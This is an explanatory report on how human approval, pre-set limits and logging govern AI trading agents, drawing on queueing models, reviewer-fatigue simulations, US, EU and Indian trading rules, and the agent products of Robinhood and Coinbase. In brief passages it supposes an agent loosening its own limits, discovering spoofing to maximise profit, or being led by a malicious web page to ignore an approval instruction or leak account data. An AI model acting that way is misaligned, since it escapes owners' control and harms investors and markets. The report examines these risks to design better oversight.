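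Suppose requests arrive at random and one reviewer takes an average of two minutes on each, or 30 an hour. If 24 requests arrive each hour, the average time from request to decision is 10 minutes. At 27 an hour it is 20 minutes, though the reviewer is idle a tenth of the time, and at 29 it is an hour. At 30 the queue grows without limit. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) separates the wait before a review starts from the total time. In this example, the wait is 8 of the 10 minutes and 18 of the 20.

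In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) applies the same theory to teams of reviewers. By that formula, a second reviewer would cut the 20 minutes to about two and a half. Besanson concludes that which actions need approval and how many reviewers to employ should be decided together, because a stricter rule means more requests.

Trading requests probably wait longer than this because they come in bursts. If a sudden market fall produces 30 requests at once, the last one waits about an hour for a decision, while prices are moving much faster than usual.

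Each request also delays the ones behind it. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) adds a congestion cost to the cost of the review itself, and this congestion cost rises more steeply as the queue gets longer. This lowers the escalation threshold, so agents should ask less often when the reviewer is busy. In the earlier example of a $600 order, a congestion cost of $1 lowers the threshold from about 93% to 90%.

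Reviewers may respond to a long queue by checking less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model of AI-assisted office work, this is rational because every minute spent on one item delays all the others. The reviewer lets more low- and medium-risk work through unread and spends less time on the rest. Some of the missed errors later create extra work, which lengthens the queue again. In trading, missed errors would be more likely to cause losses than extra work.

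### Turan's fatigue simulation

A long run of requests can also tire the reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying software. Many were chosen because they are hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe and the other 83 as dangerous, meaning they needed to be either approved or blocked. Software gives each action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones through and sends the rest to a single reviewer.

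The reviewer's reliability is the chance of stopping a dangerous action that reaches them:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer stops every dangerous action until they reach capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is 50% reliable after 50 reviews and 20% reliable after 65.

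| Reviewer capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The last two columns include both the dangerous actions that the software allowed and those that the tired reviewer approved. At all three capacities, escalating everything lets more of the dangerous actions through than escalating 64% to 72% of actions.

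Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and says the result follows from that assumption. The curve is also crude, because the reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers, even overnight. The simulation shows that too many approval requests could make an agent less safe, but experiments with real reviewers are needed to test whether they do.

The result also depends on the software's risk scores. If the software chose actions to escalate at random, every extra review would still have at least a 20% chance of stopping a dangerous action, so escalating everything would be safest. Escalating fewer actions helps only if the ones left out are safer than the rest. The owner of a trading agent can easily pick out large orders and unfamiliar shares, but a $600 order with buy and sell reversed looks as routine as the correct one.

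### Several agents sharing one person

One person may also supervise several agents at once. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model tasks that each have their own agent and lack one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. In each period, an agent can search old records for the answer or do work that doesn't need it. It can also ask the person and carry on while it waits. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The aim is to minimise the total cost of delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

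Suppose the reviewer is available in half of all periods, and two agents can't continue until they get an answer. Whichever goes second waits two extra periods on average. If delay costs $4 per period for one task and $1 for the other, the reviewer should answer the $4 task first, and the other task's two extra periods cost $2. Wang and colleagues call this extra cost the pairwise price of shared attention.

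The best order for a person to answer agents' questions is harder to find when the agents can also search for answers themselves. In one of the paper's examples, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C, which only the person can resolve, it is better to answer B first while A's agent searches the records, because the agent will probably find the answer and leave the person free for C. No priority score based on each task alone can give the right order in both cases.

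An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask a person early than to search for the answer itself, because it can keep working while it waits for a reply, whereas searching would take time away from that work.

Wang and colleagues' own method estimates the cost of each decision by adding up the pairwise prices. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. They also tested it with AI agents doing purchasing tasks. When searching was expensive and the person was rarely available, it saved 11% on average compared with a method that ignored the sharing, although results varied widely across ten trials. It saved nothing when searching was expensive but the person was always available.

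The model covers requests for information. Approvals are closer to its simpler case, where only the person can answer, because an agent can't search the records for permission to trade. If the agents have no other work to do, the person should then deal with the most costly delay first, so an urgent hedge should come before a monthly rebalancing. The model also lets agents withdraw questions they no longer need answered. A trading agent could withdraw a request once the price has moved too far for the order to make sense.

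### Trading too fast for people

*Illusion of Control*, a paper from the 2025 machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argues that human intervention fails in high-frequency trading, where computers place and cancel orders in fractions of a second. Its examples include the 2010 flash crash and the collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital. It recommends automatic circuit breakers, constraints fixed in advance, and agents that monitor themselves and escalate only ambiguous cases.

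A person cannot review a single order that must be placed within a second. Even a very fast person needs half a second to react, and much longer to read the order and think about it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about decisions that must happen this quickly.

Many AI agents are far slower than high-frequency traders. Besanson estimates that a single step by a strong language model takes tens of seconds, so a 20-second review might double the delay, whereas it would multiply a high-frequency trader's delay by thousands. For these slower agents, the number of approval requests is likely to become a problem before the time each review takes.

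Even when agents trade at high speed, people can set limits and stop strategies. *Illusion of Control* proposes circuit breakers, for example, and someone has to choose the loss at which they trip. Human judgement can matter in such decisions. Zhang's agent proposed two changes that passed every software check, and Zhang rejected both. The agent had proposed buying semiconductor shares after a rise, but Zhang thought the rise was part of a cycle and preferred to wait for prices to fall.

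Stopping a strategy is less reliable than setting its limits in advance. A *kill switch* immediately cancels open orders and blocks new ones, but someone has to notice the problem first. If a faulty agent buys $1,000 of shares every second and its owner takes 30 seconds to react, it will have bought $30,000 of shares. A cumulative limit stops the buying at a set total even if nobody is watching. People can therefore control a very fast strategy only if software enforces their limits until they can respond.

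Approving every order does not replace such limits, even when there is time to do it. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 systems that use language models to trade options, and found that 17 could trade without mandatory human approval of each order and only three always required it. Two brokers' products that required approval still allowed trades with no limit on the possible loss. With no such limit, a single mistaken approval can expose someone to an unlimited loss, for example if the order sells an option to buy shares they don't own.

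### Batches, whole plans and expired requests

A reviewer can save time by handling related requests together. If the reviewer spends half of each 20-second review recalling the account's holdings and goals, twenty orders take 210 seconds in one batch instead of 400 seconds separately. But if the reviewer checks only once an hour, each request waits half an hour on average, which adds about $44 of price risk to a $10,000 order. Batches therefore suit rebalancing better than hedging. The reviewer may also be tempted to press "approve all" without reading the list. Wang and colleagues' model doesn't show how large a batch should be because it allows only one answer per period, though they note that people often answer several questions in one sitting.

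Approving a whole plan also lets the reviewer judge the result as well as the individual orders. For the rebalancing agent, the request could show that the account will hold $5,000 of each company after both trades. If the buy and sell were reversed, it would show $6,200 and $3,800, and the error would be much easier to spot than in either order alone. The approval should also set a maximum quantity and an acceptable price range, so that the agent has to ask again if conditions change.

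The drawback is that a mistake in a plan can affect every order under it. One of Zhang's strategies was meant to limit any single share to a percentage of the account. The limit was written as 12, but the software measured holdings as decimals (0.2 meant 20%), so no holding could reach it. The agent found the mistake in its nightly review, and Zhang approved the correction.

Besanson, like IMDA, recommends refusing an action if nobody answers the approval request. The deadline for an answer is the action's *reversibility window*, the period before the cost of undoing it starts to rise. In Besanson's example, a company's purchasing agent needs approval for any order of €50,000 or more, and the system refuses the order after ten minutes without an answer. Approving by default would remove the check when reviewers are too busy to carry it out.

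Besanson compares the reversibility window with the average wait, but many answers can come too late even when the average wait fits within the window. In the queue with 24 requests an hour, the average time to a decision is ten minutes, and 37% of requests take longer. At 27 an hour, 61% take longer than ten minutes. For 95% of requests to be decided within ten minutes, a reviewer who can clear 30 an hour should receive only about 12.

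Refusing an unanswered request can also leave the owner exposed, if the request was for a hedge or for the sale of a risky holding. Zhang's system exempts orders that close an option position from its limits on order value, because closing the position reduces risk. An owner could similarly let unanswered purchase requests expire but authorise certain protective sales in advance, with software checking that each sale reduces the holding.

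A late approval can also do harm if the situation has changed. In Zhang's system, an approval link works once and expires after 24 hours, and a new draft from the chat assistant cancels an older one for the same strategy. The system does not apply a change if the strategy has altered since the agent proposed it. For single orders, the approval screen shows the current price and how far it has moved since the request.

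An order could also expire automatically if the price moves too far. For the share with 25% volatility, a limit of 0.2% in either direction would cancel about a quarter of orders that took exactly five minutes to approve, while a limit of 0.5% would cancel fewer than one in a hundred.

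## What trading rules require before, during and after an order

Securities law already requires brokers and trading firms to refuse some orders automatically. Firms automated much of their trading long before language models existed, and regulators in the United States and Europe responded mainly with pre-authorised limits. People set the limits, authorise new strategies, decide on exceptions and review the records, but neither the main US rule nor its European counterpart requires a person to approve every order.

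### The US market access rule

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. It covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private electronic market). According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), this includes brokers whose customers send orders through the broker's connection. The rule does not mention AI, but it affects orders from a private investor's agent because the agent can reach a US exchange only through such a broker.

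The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires the broker to set credit or capital thresholds in advance, for each customer and for itself as a whole, and to reject any order that would exceed them. Where appropriate, the broker must also set narrower thresholds, for instance by industry or by security. The thresholds apply to the total across orders, so if a broker allows an account $6,000 of open orders and the agent already has ten $600 orders open, the software rejects the eleventh.

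The broker must also reject orders that look like mistakes. Its software checks price and size, either order by order or over a short period, and looks for duplicates. It might catch the rebalancing agent's repeated purchase of B even if the owner had set no daily limit. But the software can't reliably identify mistakes, because two identical orders within a minute can be deliberate.

The rule sets no dollar figures. It requires "appropriate" limits and "reasonably designed" controls, so each broker chooses its own numbers and may have to defend them later. The financial limits are meant to contain the broker's losses, not the customer's. A broker loses nothing when a customer with plenty of cash buys 300 shares instead of 30. An owner who wants protection from that mistake needs tighter limits than the broker's.

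The limits must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. Neither a customer nor the company that built the customer's agent can substitute its own checks for the broker's. The only exception is that the broker may assign some regulatory compliance checks by contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better, but the broker assigning the checks remains responsible for them. Exclusive control is useful with AI agents because an agent might loosen a limit that gets in its way if it could edit its own settings.

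Each year, the broker must review its controls and its chief executive must certify that they comply. This makes a named person answerable for the limits, which is part of what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires. An annual signature can become as much of a formality as a click on "approve", but the SEC enforced the rule against Knight Capital after the firm's 2012 trading accident.

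### Europe's RTS 6

The EU's rules are more specific about human involvement. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Before an algorithm that executes orders goes live, the firm must test it, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise it. The firm must also limit the number of securities the algorithm trades and markets it uses, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it builds up. The regulation's preamble recommends cautious limits and closer monitoring at first.

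After launch, every order goes through automatic checks. Price collars block orders outside a set price range. Other limits cap the value of an order, the number of shares in it and the number of messages the firm sends to the exchange. The firm must count an order towards these limits as soon as it sends the order.

Suppose a European firm's agent has to buy 30,000 shares at about €20 each, or €600,000 in total. It splits the purchase into 20 orders of 1,500 shares (€30,000 each) and sends one per second. The limits below are invented, because RTS 6 leaves firms to set their own.

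| Stage | Control | Effect on this purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | A designated person authorises the agent, and the firm sets its limits | The agent may trade 50 named shares |
| Whole purchase | Warning above €500,000, absolute limit of €1 million | A trader sees the warning and confirms |
| Each small order | At most €50,000, at a price between €19.40 and €20.60 | All 20 pass unless the price moves more than 3% |
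| Running total | No more than the original €600,000 | Software refuses a 21st order |
| During trading | Alerts within five seconds, and a kill switch | Staff can cancel orders that haven't filled |
| After trading | The firm compares its records with those of the exchange and its broker | Missing or unexpected trades show up |
| Next trading day | Surveillance alerts | Staff investigate possible manipulation |

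The warning and the running total follow ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator. ESMA says firms should check the original order, each smaller order it is split into, and the running total. It does not accept checks on the smaller orders alone, because an algorithm stuck in a loop could send any number of them.

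In this example, people make only two decisions before the shares are bought: one authorises the agent and another confirms the large purchase. If the agent chose the wrong one of the 50 permitted shares, the order would still pass every automatic check. The trader might notice the mistake, but only because the purchase was unusually large and triggered a warning.

The law relies heavily on software because trading volumes are too high for a person to approve each order. RTS 6 requires firms to test every year whether their systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. A firm that peaked at 200,000 orders in a day would have to show it could handle 400,000. One reviewer, spending 20 seconds on each order, would need about 2,200 hours to approve that many.

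### Warnings, absolute limits and exceptions

A *soft block* is a warning that a trader can override, and a *hard block* is a limit that neither the trader nor the trading desk can override. ESMA treats hard blocks as compulsory under RTS 6 and strongly recommends soft blocks, set at lower thresholds. Traders must not be able to get around a hard block by splitting a large order into smaller ones.

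ESMA recommends making soft blocks take some effort to dismiss, for example by having the trader retype the order's details. This should help prevent reflexive approval, although ESMA gives no figures on how many mistakes it catches. Several warnings in a row should also alert the staff who monitor trading. Relying on warnings is risky because traders can override them, as one did in an accident for which UK regulators fined Citigroup in 2024.

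The European Commission's regulation lets a firm go ahead with an order that its own limits have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management staff must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. ESMA adds that nobody should override a hard block without first reviewing the limit. This override process is a demanding form of runtime approval, because the trader who wants the trade can't approve it alone.

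Having staff review blocked orders is also practical, because such orders are rare. If limits blocked one in 10,000 of a firm's 200,000 daily orders, staff would have 20 to review and could spend ten minutes on each. The owner of a private account usually has no risk department to ask. A possible substitute is a delay, so that when the owner raises a limit, the agent cannot use the new limit until the next day.

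RTS 6 also requires the trading system to switch an algorithm off after it has executed its strategy a set number of times, regardless of risk, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. For an AI agent, this would mean a compulsory human check after, say, every 200 trades, however ordinary each one looked. The check would catch mistakes that build up slowly without triggering a size limit, provided the person reviewed the trades before turning the agent back on.

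### Five seconds and the kill switch

While a firm is sending orders, both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk team must monitor it. The European Commission's text requires alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. The human response must come "as soon as possible", but the text sets no specific time limit for it.

In the example of one €30,000 order per second, five orders worth €150,000 in total could go out before the alert appears. The whole purchase takes 20 seconds, so a person who needs half a minute to read the alert and react cannot stop any of it. Someone who reacts seven seconds after the alert can stop the last eight orders, but the firm will already own 18,000 shares worth about €360,000. The five-second rule is therefore most useful for faults that continue for minutes.

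The kill switch in RTS 6 applies only to unexecuted orders. The firm must be able to cancel any or all of them immediately, on every market it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order, so that someone can stop a single faulty agent without cancelling everyone else's orders.

Cancelling open orders doesn't stop an algorithm from sending new ones, so the firm needs separate arrangements for shutting it down. The firm must be able to do this without disrupting the market and have another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. Switching off an agent that has bought shares but not yet hedged them can be riskier than leaving it running, unless somebody takes over.

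### Why human approval doesn't exempt an agent

EU law defines algorithmic trading as involving limited or no human intervention. According to ESMA, trading is algorithmic if a computer decides any part of the order, such as whether to trade, when, at what price or in what quantity. An agent that makes any of these decisions therefore falls within the definition even if a trader approves every order. Using an algorithm only to identify opportunities doesn't count, as long as the execution isn't algorithmic either.

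So a firm can't avoid the required limits by adding an approval button. RTS 6 does relax its testing requirement when people are more deeply involved. Its preamble exempts algorithms that only make investment decisions if people then execute the orders by non-automated means. The exemption depends on what people do, which partly answers DiNapoli's complaint that being "in the loop" sets no minimum quality.

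Responsibility is less clear when the agent belongs to a private investor, because RTS 6 applies to investment firms. According to ESMA, a firm that executes an order started by someone else's algorithm is engaged in algorithmic trading and must comply. Read literally, this could require a broker to apply RTS 6 to orders from its customers' AI agents. The law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, finds it unclear how that would work and wonders whether ESMA had only outsourced trading in mind.

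ESMA is firmer about agents that a trading firm buys or rents. The firm remains fully responsible for them and must be able to monitor, suspend or end their trading without the supplier's consent. A firm whose agent runs on a technology company's servers therefore needs its own way to stop the agent from trading.

### India's speed threshold

India's rules for private investors' algorithms depend on how fast they place orders. National Stock Exchange (NSE) standards set the threshold at ten orders per second on each exchange, according to Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*. An investor whose own algorithm stays within the threshold doesn't have to register it individually. A faster algorithm must be registered with the exchange through the broker and needs fresh approval if its logic changes. Brokers must reject orders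 above the threshold unless they come from a registered algorithm.

India's markets regulator, SEBI (2025), extended the rollout in stages, and the framework has covered all brokers since 1 April 2026. *NSE's New Retail Algo Trading Rules*, from the broker Kotak Neo, still gave the figure of ten in July 2026.

A threshold of ten orders per second equals 36,000 an hour. An AI agent that needs tens of seconds for each step will rarely come close, unless a single step produces a large batch of orders. The threshold separates very fast algorithms from the rest, but it is a poor measure of the risk to the investor, because an agent can stay well below it and still put a whole account into the wrong share with one order.

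Slow algorithms still face other controls. According to NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), the exchange treats every order a client sends through an API (a software connection) as algorithmic and requires a tag on it, whatever its speed. The exchange also bans algorithms from placing market orders, which accept the best price available. An agent must therefore name a price, which limits how much it can overpay per share but not how many shares it can buy.

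The lighter treatment is meant for people who write their own algorithms. Companies that supply algorithms to investors must register each one, and it must run on the broker's servers. If the algorithm is a "black box", whose logic users can't see, the supplier must also register as a research analyst and keep a detailed report on it. Many AI agents seem to fit that description.

In November 2026, Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported that NSE had warned brokers against classifying ordinary investors as "tech-savvy" to give them direct access. That access is for investors who use programming knowledge to develop algorithms. They must sign a declaration of eligibility and give up the exchange's complaints process for losses caused by the algorithm's logic. It is unclear whether someone who instructs a language model in plain English would qualify. SEBI was preparing guidelines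 on AI in capital markets that month, according to Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026).

### Does a new prompt or model need fresh approval?

In Europe, the designated person must authorise the launch of a trading algorithm and every substantial update to it. The European Commission's regulation also requires a record of what each material change was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. A person must review a proposed change before it reaches live trading, and the depth of the review should match the size of the change.

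ESMA defines a material change or substantial update as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include changing how the algorithm decides on price, timing or quantity, using it in new markets, altering a kill switch, replacing a supplier and retraining a machine-learning component. Firms must retest the algorithm after any material change.

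ESMA doesn't mention prompts, the written instructions given to a language model, but its definition covers many changes to them. If a prompt tells an agent to sell any share that has fallen 10%, changing the figure to 5% changes a decision rule. Correcting a spelling mistake probably doesn't, but language models can respond differently to the same instruction in different words. A firm could find out by running the old and new prompts on the same past market data and comparing the orders. Armesto and Kolb similarly propose measuring how an envelope changes when someone rewords the instructions.

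A new model is a clearer case, because the model makes the decisions. Switching to another company's model is a change of supplier, and a new version from the same company has much the same effect as retraining. So to comply, a firm has to know when the model changes. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of the US body's 2026 oversight report, suggests recording which version a firm used and when. Firms could also ask suppliers for advance notice of updates, or for a version that stays fixed until the firm has tested the next one.

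Some agents keep notes on past trades and use them in later decisions, so their behaviour changes without any update. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm could guard against this by repeating its tests at fixed intervals, even when it hasn't deliberately changed anything.

If a European investment firm used an agent like Zhang's, which rewrote its own strategies overnight, a person would need to authorise any substantial change. Until then, the old strategy could keep running under its existing limits.

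### What records add

Both systems require records as well as limits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a US broker's surveillance staff must receive a report immediately after each trade made through its market access. In Europe, RTS 6 requires an automated surveillance system that covers every order and can replay past trading. The system must produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by its end if the process includes manual steps.

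Replaying orders in sequence can reveal manipulation that checks on single orders would miss. For example, a trader might place large orders to buy a share, wait for the price to rise, sell, and then cancel the buy orders. Each order could be within its limits, and only the sequence would show the intention to mislead other traders. An AI agent told to maximise profit might discover this tactic by itself, so its firm needs to look for it.

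Firms must also compare their own records with those of exchanges, brokers and clearing firms, in real time if the data arrives that quickly. Suppose an agent's records show 220 shares of B but the broker's show 250. Without this comparison, the agent would base its next orders on the wrong holding. Keeping records helps prevent further losses here, as long as somebody acts on the mismatch.

An ordinary order log records what an agent did but not why. FINRA suggests that firms also store prompts and outputs. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable. CMS says that many AI tools may not be. Even a complete record of what a language model wrote before placing an order might not show what caused the decision.

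ESMA expects firms to record how often each control triggers and to use those counts when they revise it. A limit that blocks fifty orders a day may be too tight, or the algorithm may be faulty. If a limit has blocked nothing for a year, the agent may be reliable or the limit may be far too loose. A firm can find out which by sending deliberately wrong orders in a test system.

### What a log cannot undo

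Once an order has filled, neither the log nor the kill switch can reverse it. Exchanges can cancel trades only in narrow circumstances. In the US, a broker has generally had 30 minutes after a trade to ask an exchange to cancel it as "clearly erroneous", and the main test is how far the trade price was from the market price.

The owner in the earlier example, who reads the agent's log in the evening, would be hours too late to request a cancellation. The reversed rebalancing trades wouldn't qualify anyway, because they were made at normal market prices. Cancelling them would move the loss to the people on the other side, who had no reason to suspect a mistake and may already have sold the shares or made other trades that depend on them.

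The 30-minute limit also affects whether an agent should log a trade or ask for approval first, because logging works best when losses can be recovered. A daily review is too late to recover the loss from a trade at an absurd price, but an automatic alert within minutes keeps recovery possible.

### Rules written for AI

Regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI agents. FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral, so a broker has the same duty to supervise its business whether a person or an agent does the work. It suggests that firms consider where to put a "human in the loop", how to track an agent's actions and which guardrails should restrict it. These correspond to approval, logging and limits, but FINRA lets each firm decide how to combine them. Ruppert's article on agents also creates no new requirements.

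Some firms use generative AI only to produce trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often with no human involved. ESMA wants firms to consider the risks of those signals when they set their limits, even if the software that places the orders is old and well tested. A limit set for a simple formula may be too loose for a language model that occasionally misreads a news story.

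In 2024, following a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, ESMA and national regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls. Most firms had them, but their methods varied and were not always robust. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority published a review of several firms' algorithmic trading controls in August 2025. According to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*, ESMA has moved from asking whether firms have controls to asking whether they can prove that the controls work. Firms using AI agents would have to show that their controls also cover the kinds of mistake that older algorithms didn't make.

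The EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal requirement for human oversight of AI, but it doesn't currently apply to trading agents. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. ESMA confirms that algorithmic trading is not on the list of high-risk uses. According to CMS, the financial uses on the list are assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. An agent that traded shares and also decided on loans could therefore fall under Article 14, but only for the loans.

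Even for those uses, the requirement is not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. A trading agent that deals directly with people may still have to meet the Act's transparency rules, for example by disclosing that it is an AI. ESMA also notes that the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year, so trading could be added later.

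## How brokers and payment networks set an agent's limits

Trading rules require firms to check orders, but an owner who wants tighter control over an agent depends on the settings that a broker or card company offers. These products are hard to compare directly because they differ in when they request approval and what an approval covers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 widely used agent systems and divides runtime approval into six dimensions, which make a useful checklist for comparing them. The last column below applies these dimensions to a trading agent.

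| Dimension | Examples from the survey | For a trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | A command, a change to a file, a plan | An order, or a complete rebalancing |
| How much one approval covers | One command, or all such commands for a session | One order, or all orders in A this week |
| What triggers a request | Every action, or only those judged risky | Every order, or only those above $700 |
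| How the person can respond | Allow or refuse, and sometimes edit or comment | Approve, refuse or reduce the quantity |
| How the system avoids too many requests | "Always allow", or approval of a whole plan | Standing permission for small orders |
| What the person sees | The bare command, or a file before and after the change | The order alone, or the holdings before and after it |

The survey covers agents that write code, operate computers or do office work, but it includes no brokers. Fifteen of the 21 systems use runtime approval, and 16 let people set boundaries such as permitted folders or websites. Most approval requests cover a single command and show little more than its text. Requests that show a plan or a before-and-after comparison are the most informative, but they are much rarer. A trading product that copied the common design would show an owner "sell 30 B", leaving them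 to work out that the agent had reversed the trade.

Wang and colleagues particularly criticise "always allow" buttons, because each click widens what the agent may do and people rarely narrow it again. An alternative is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can act without asking. According to the survey, the AI company Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut its coding agent's approval requests by 84%. The nearest equivalent in trading is a separate account, although an investor can't discard losses made there as a programmer can discard a failed experiment.

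### Robinhood's separate account

The US broker Robinhood chose this design when it opened to outside AI agents in May 2026. According to Robinhood (2026), the agent trades from a dedicated account and can spend only what the customer deposits there. The customer gets a notification of every trade, can follow a live record of activity and profits, and can disconnect the agent with one tap. At launch, agents could trade only shares. By November, according to the comparison site Finder, they could also trade options and crypto.

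The account balance acts as a pre-authorised limit. If the owner deposits $1,200 and the account can't borrow, a mistaken $6,000 order fails for lack of money. But the balance doesn't limit how often the agent trades. Suppose the agent sells everything and buys it back every ten minutes, and each round trip costs 0.05%. After a trading day of 39 round trips, the account has lost about 2%, even if prices don't move.

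The balance is a firm limit on losses only while the agent can't lose more than the account holds, as when it buys shares with cash rather than borrowed money. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which set the terms for employees testing the company's own agent before its release, allowed for accounts that borrow and warned that losses could exceed the initial investment. Those terms don't apply to customers, but an owner relying on a separate account to limit losses should check whether it can borrow.

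Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says an outside agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances and past orders, but can place trades in only one. This wider access could improve the agent's decisions, for example by showing that the customer already holds a lot of company A in another account. It also sends the information to an AI company, whose own terms then govern it. Keeping a small balance in the trading account does not protect the customer if someone tricks the agent into revealing what it has read.

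### Who enforces the approval

Robinhood gives outside agents separate tools for reviewing and placing an order. According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, the review tool simulates the order and returns any warnings. A careful agent would run the simulation, show the customer the result and place the order only after the customer approves.

However, the agent operates both tools, so splitting them allows for approval but doesn't require it. Robinhood warns customers that an agent can trade without their confirmation if they have told it not to ask, and in its launch announcement it promised previews only "when appropriate".

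How well a rule protects the owner depends on what enforces it. Wang and colleagues rank methods of enforcement by reliability. The weakest is an instruction to the model, such as "always ask me before trading", because the model may misinterpret it or text on a malicious web page may cause the model to ignore it. Separate software that applies a fixed rule is much more reliable. For example, an owner has a real veto if their broker refuses every order until they tap a button in the broker's app. If the owner has only told the agent to check first, the veto depends on the agent following that instruction.

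Robinhood has since moved towards the stronger version. In September 2026 it announced its own agents, which run inside its app. Robinhood (2026) said that customers approve each trade by default and can change this setting at any time. Finder reported in November that approvals for outside agents were being rolled out but were not yet available to every customer. Two customers with the same balance and activity record therefore might not both have a dependable way to refuse a trade.

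Owners may not keep the default approvals on for long. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which lets an agent carry out a standing instruction day and night. An overnight strategy can't do much if each trade has to wait until the owner is awake to approve it. The terms of the employee test allowed automations to run as often as once a minute, or 390 times in a US trading day. If each run proposed one order and each review took 20 seconds, the owner would spend more than two hours a day approving orders. Many owners would probably turn approvals off, which would leave the balance as the main limit.

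Under the same test terms, pausing an automation stopped new instructions but didn't cancel orders that Robinhood had already received. A private owner who disconnects an agent should therefore check for open orders separately. By contrast, a European trading firm's kill switch must be able to cancel open orders.

### A card with a compulsory limit

Robinhood's credit card for agents has a simpler rule. Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* says that customers must set a monthly limit unless they choose to approve each purchase, so logging is never the only control. Approval requests appear in Robinhood's banking app, which is separate from the agent, so the agent can't simply report that the customer agreed.

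A monthly limit of $300 still allows an agent to make one bad purchase of $300, or thirty of $10, every month. With approval but no limit, one careless tap could authorise a $2,000 purchase. Customers can use both settings, which would be safest for an agent that shops often.

The agent pays by fetching a virtual card number and entering it at the checkout. A dishonest shop could copy the number, but it wouldn't have the customer's main card number, and the customer can delete the virtual card. The spending limit would still apply, because the card company enforces it whoever uses the number.

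### Coinbase, Webull and read-only access

The crypto exchange Coinbase launched a similar service, Coinbase for Agents, in June 2026. Coinbase said that agents would operate "within limits you control" and compared the arrangement to giving someone a gift card instead of a bank account, as BeInCrypto's *Coinbase Opens Crypto Trading to AI Agents Through New Tool* reported. The comparison fits one of the options, an isolated portfolio from which the agent can't see the customer's other holdings, which is narrower than Robinhood's read access. But the agent could also work from the customer's main account balance, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the comparison doesn't fit that option.

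Coinbase added some of the limits after launch. At launch, BeInCrypto described maximum trade sizes and spending caps as upcoming features. In November, Coinbase let customers set trading limits and choose which products an agent may trade (PYMNTS, *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades*, 2026). Coinbase's servers enforce these controls, so they should hold even when an agent ignores its instructions (Bulusu, *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading*, 2026).

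Product permissions became more important that month because Coinbase had just started letting agents trade perpetual futures for eligible customers outside the United States. These contracts follow an asset's price, never expire and usually involve leverage, which multiplies gains and losses. At ten times leverage, a $500 deposit controls a $5,000 position, and a fall of about 10% wipes out the deposit. A $500 limit on the deposit therefore allows a position ten times larger than a $500 limit on the notional value, which is the full size of the position.

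Whether Coinbase's customers must approve each trade depends on how they connect an AI app to the exchange. The ChatGPT plugin requires approval for every order, while a separate connection allows automated trading without approval, according to EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Fees and Order Controls for ChatGPT Trading Plugin* (2026). The Defiant's *Coinbase Opens Deribit-Powered Perpetuals to AI Agents* (2026) reports that approvals for futures trades also depend on the AI app. Customers who switch apps may therefore lose the ability to approve trades, even if they change no settings at Coinbase.

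Webull, another US broker, also lets customers use their own agents. Finder notes that Webull supports futures and event contracts, which Robinhood's agents couldn't yet trade in November. Restricting an agent to certain products is more useful when it has a wider range available.

The tightest restriction is read-only access, under which the agent studies the account and the owner places any orders. The agent can't buy the wrong quantity or send an order twice, but it can still give bad advice, which the owner may follow. Read-only access also doesn't protect privacy, because the agent can still see the account. It works well for monthly rebalancing, where the owner has two orders to enter and plenty of time.

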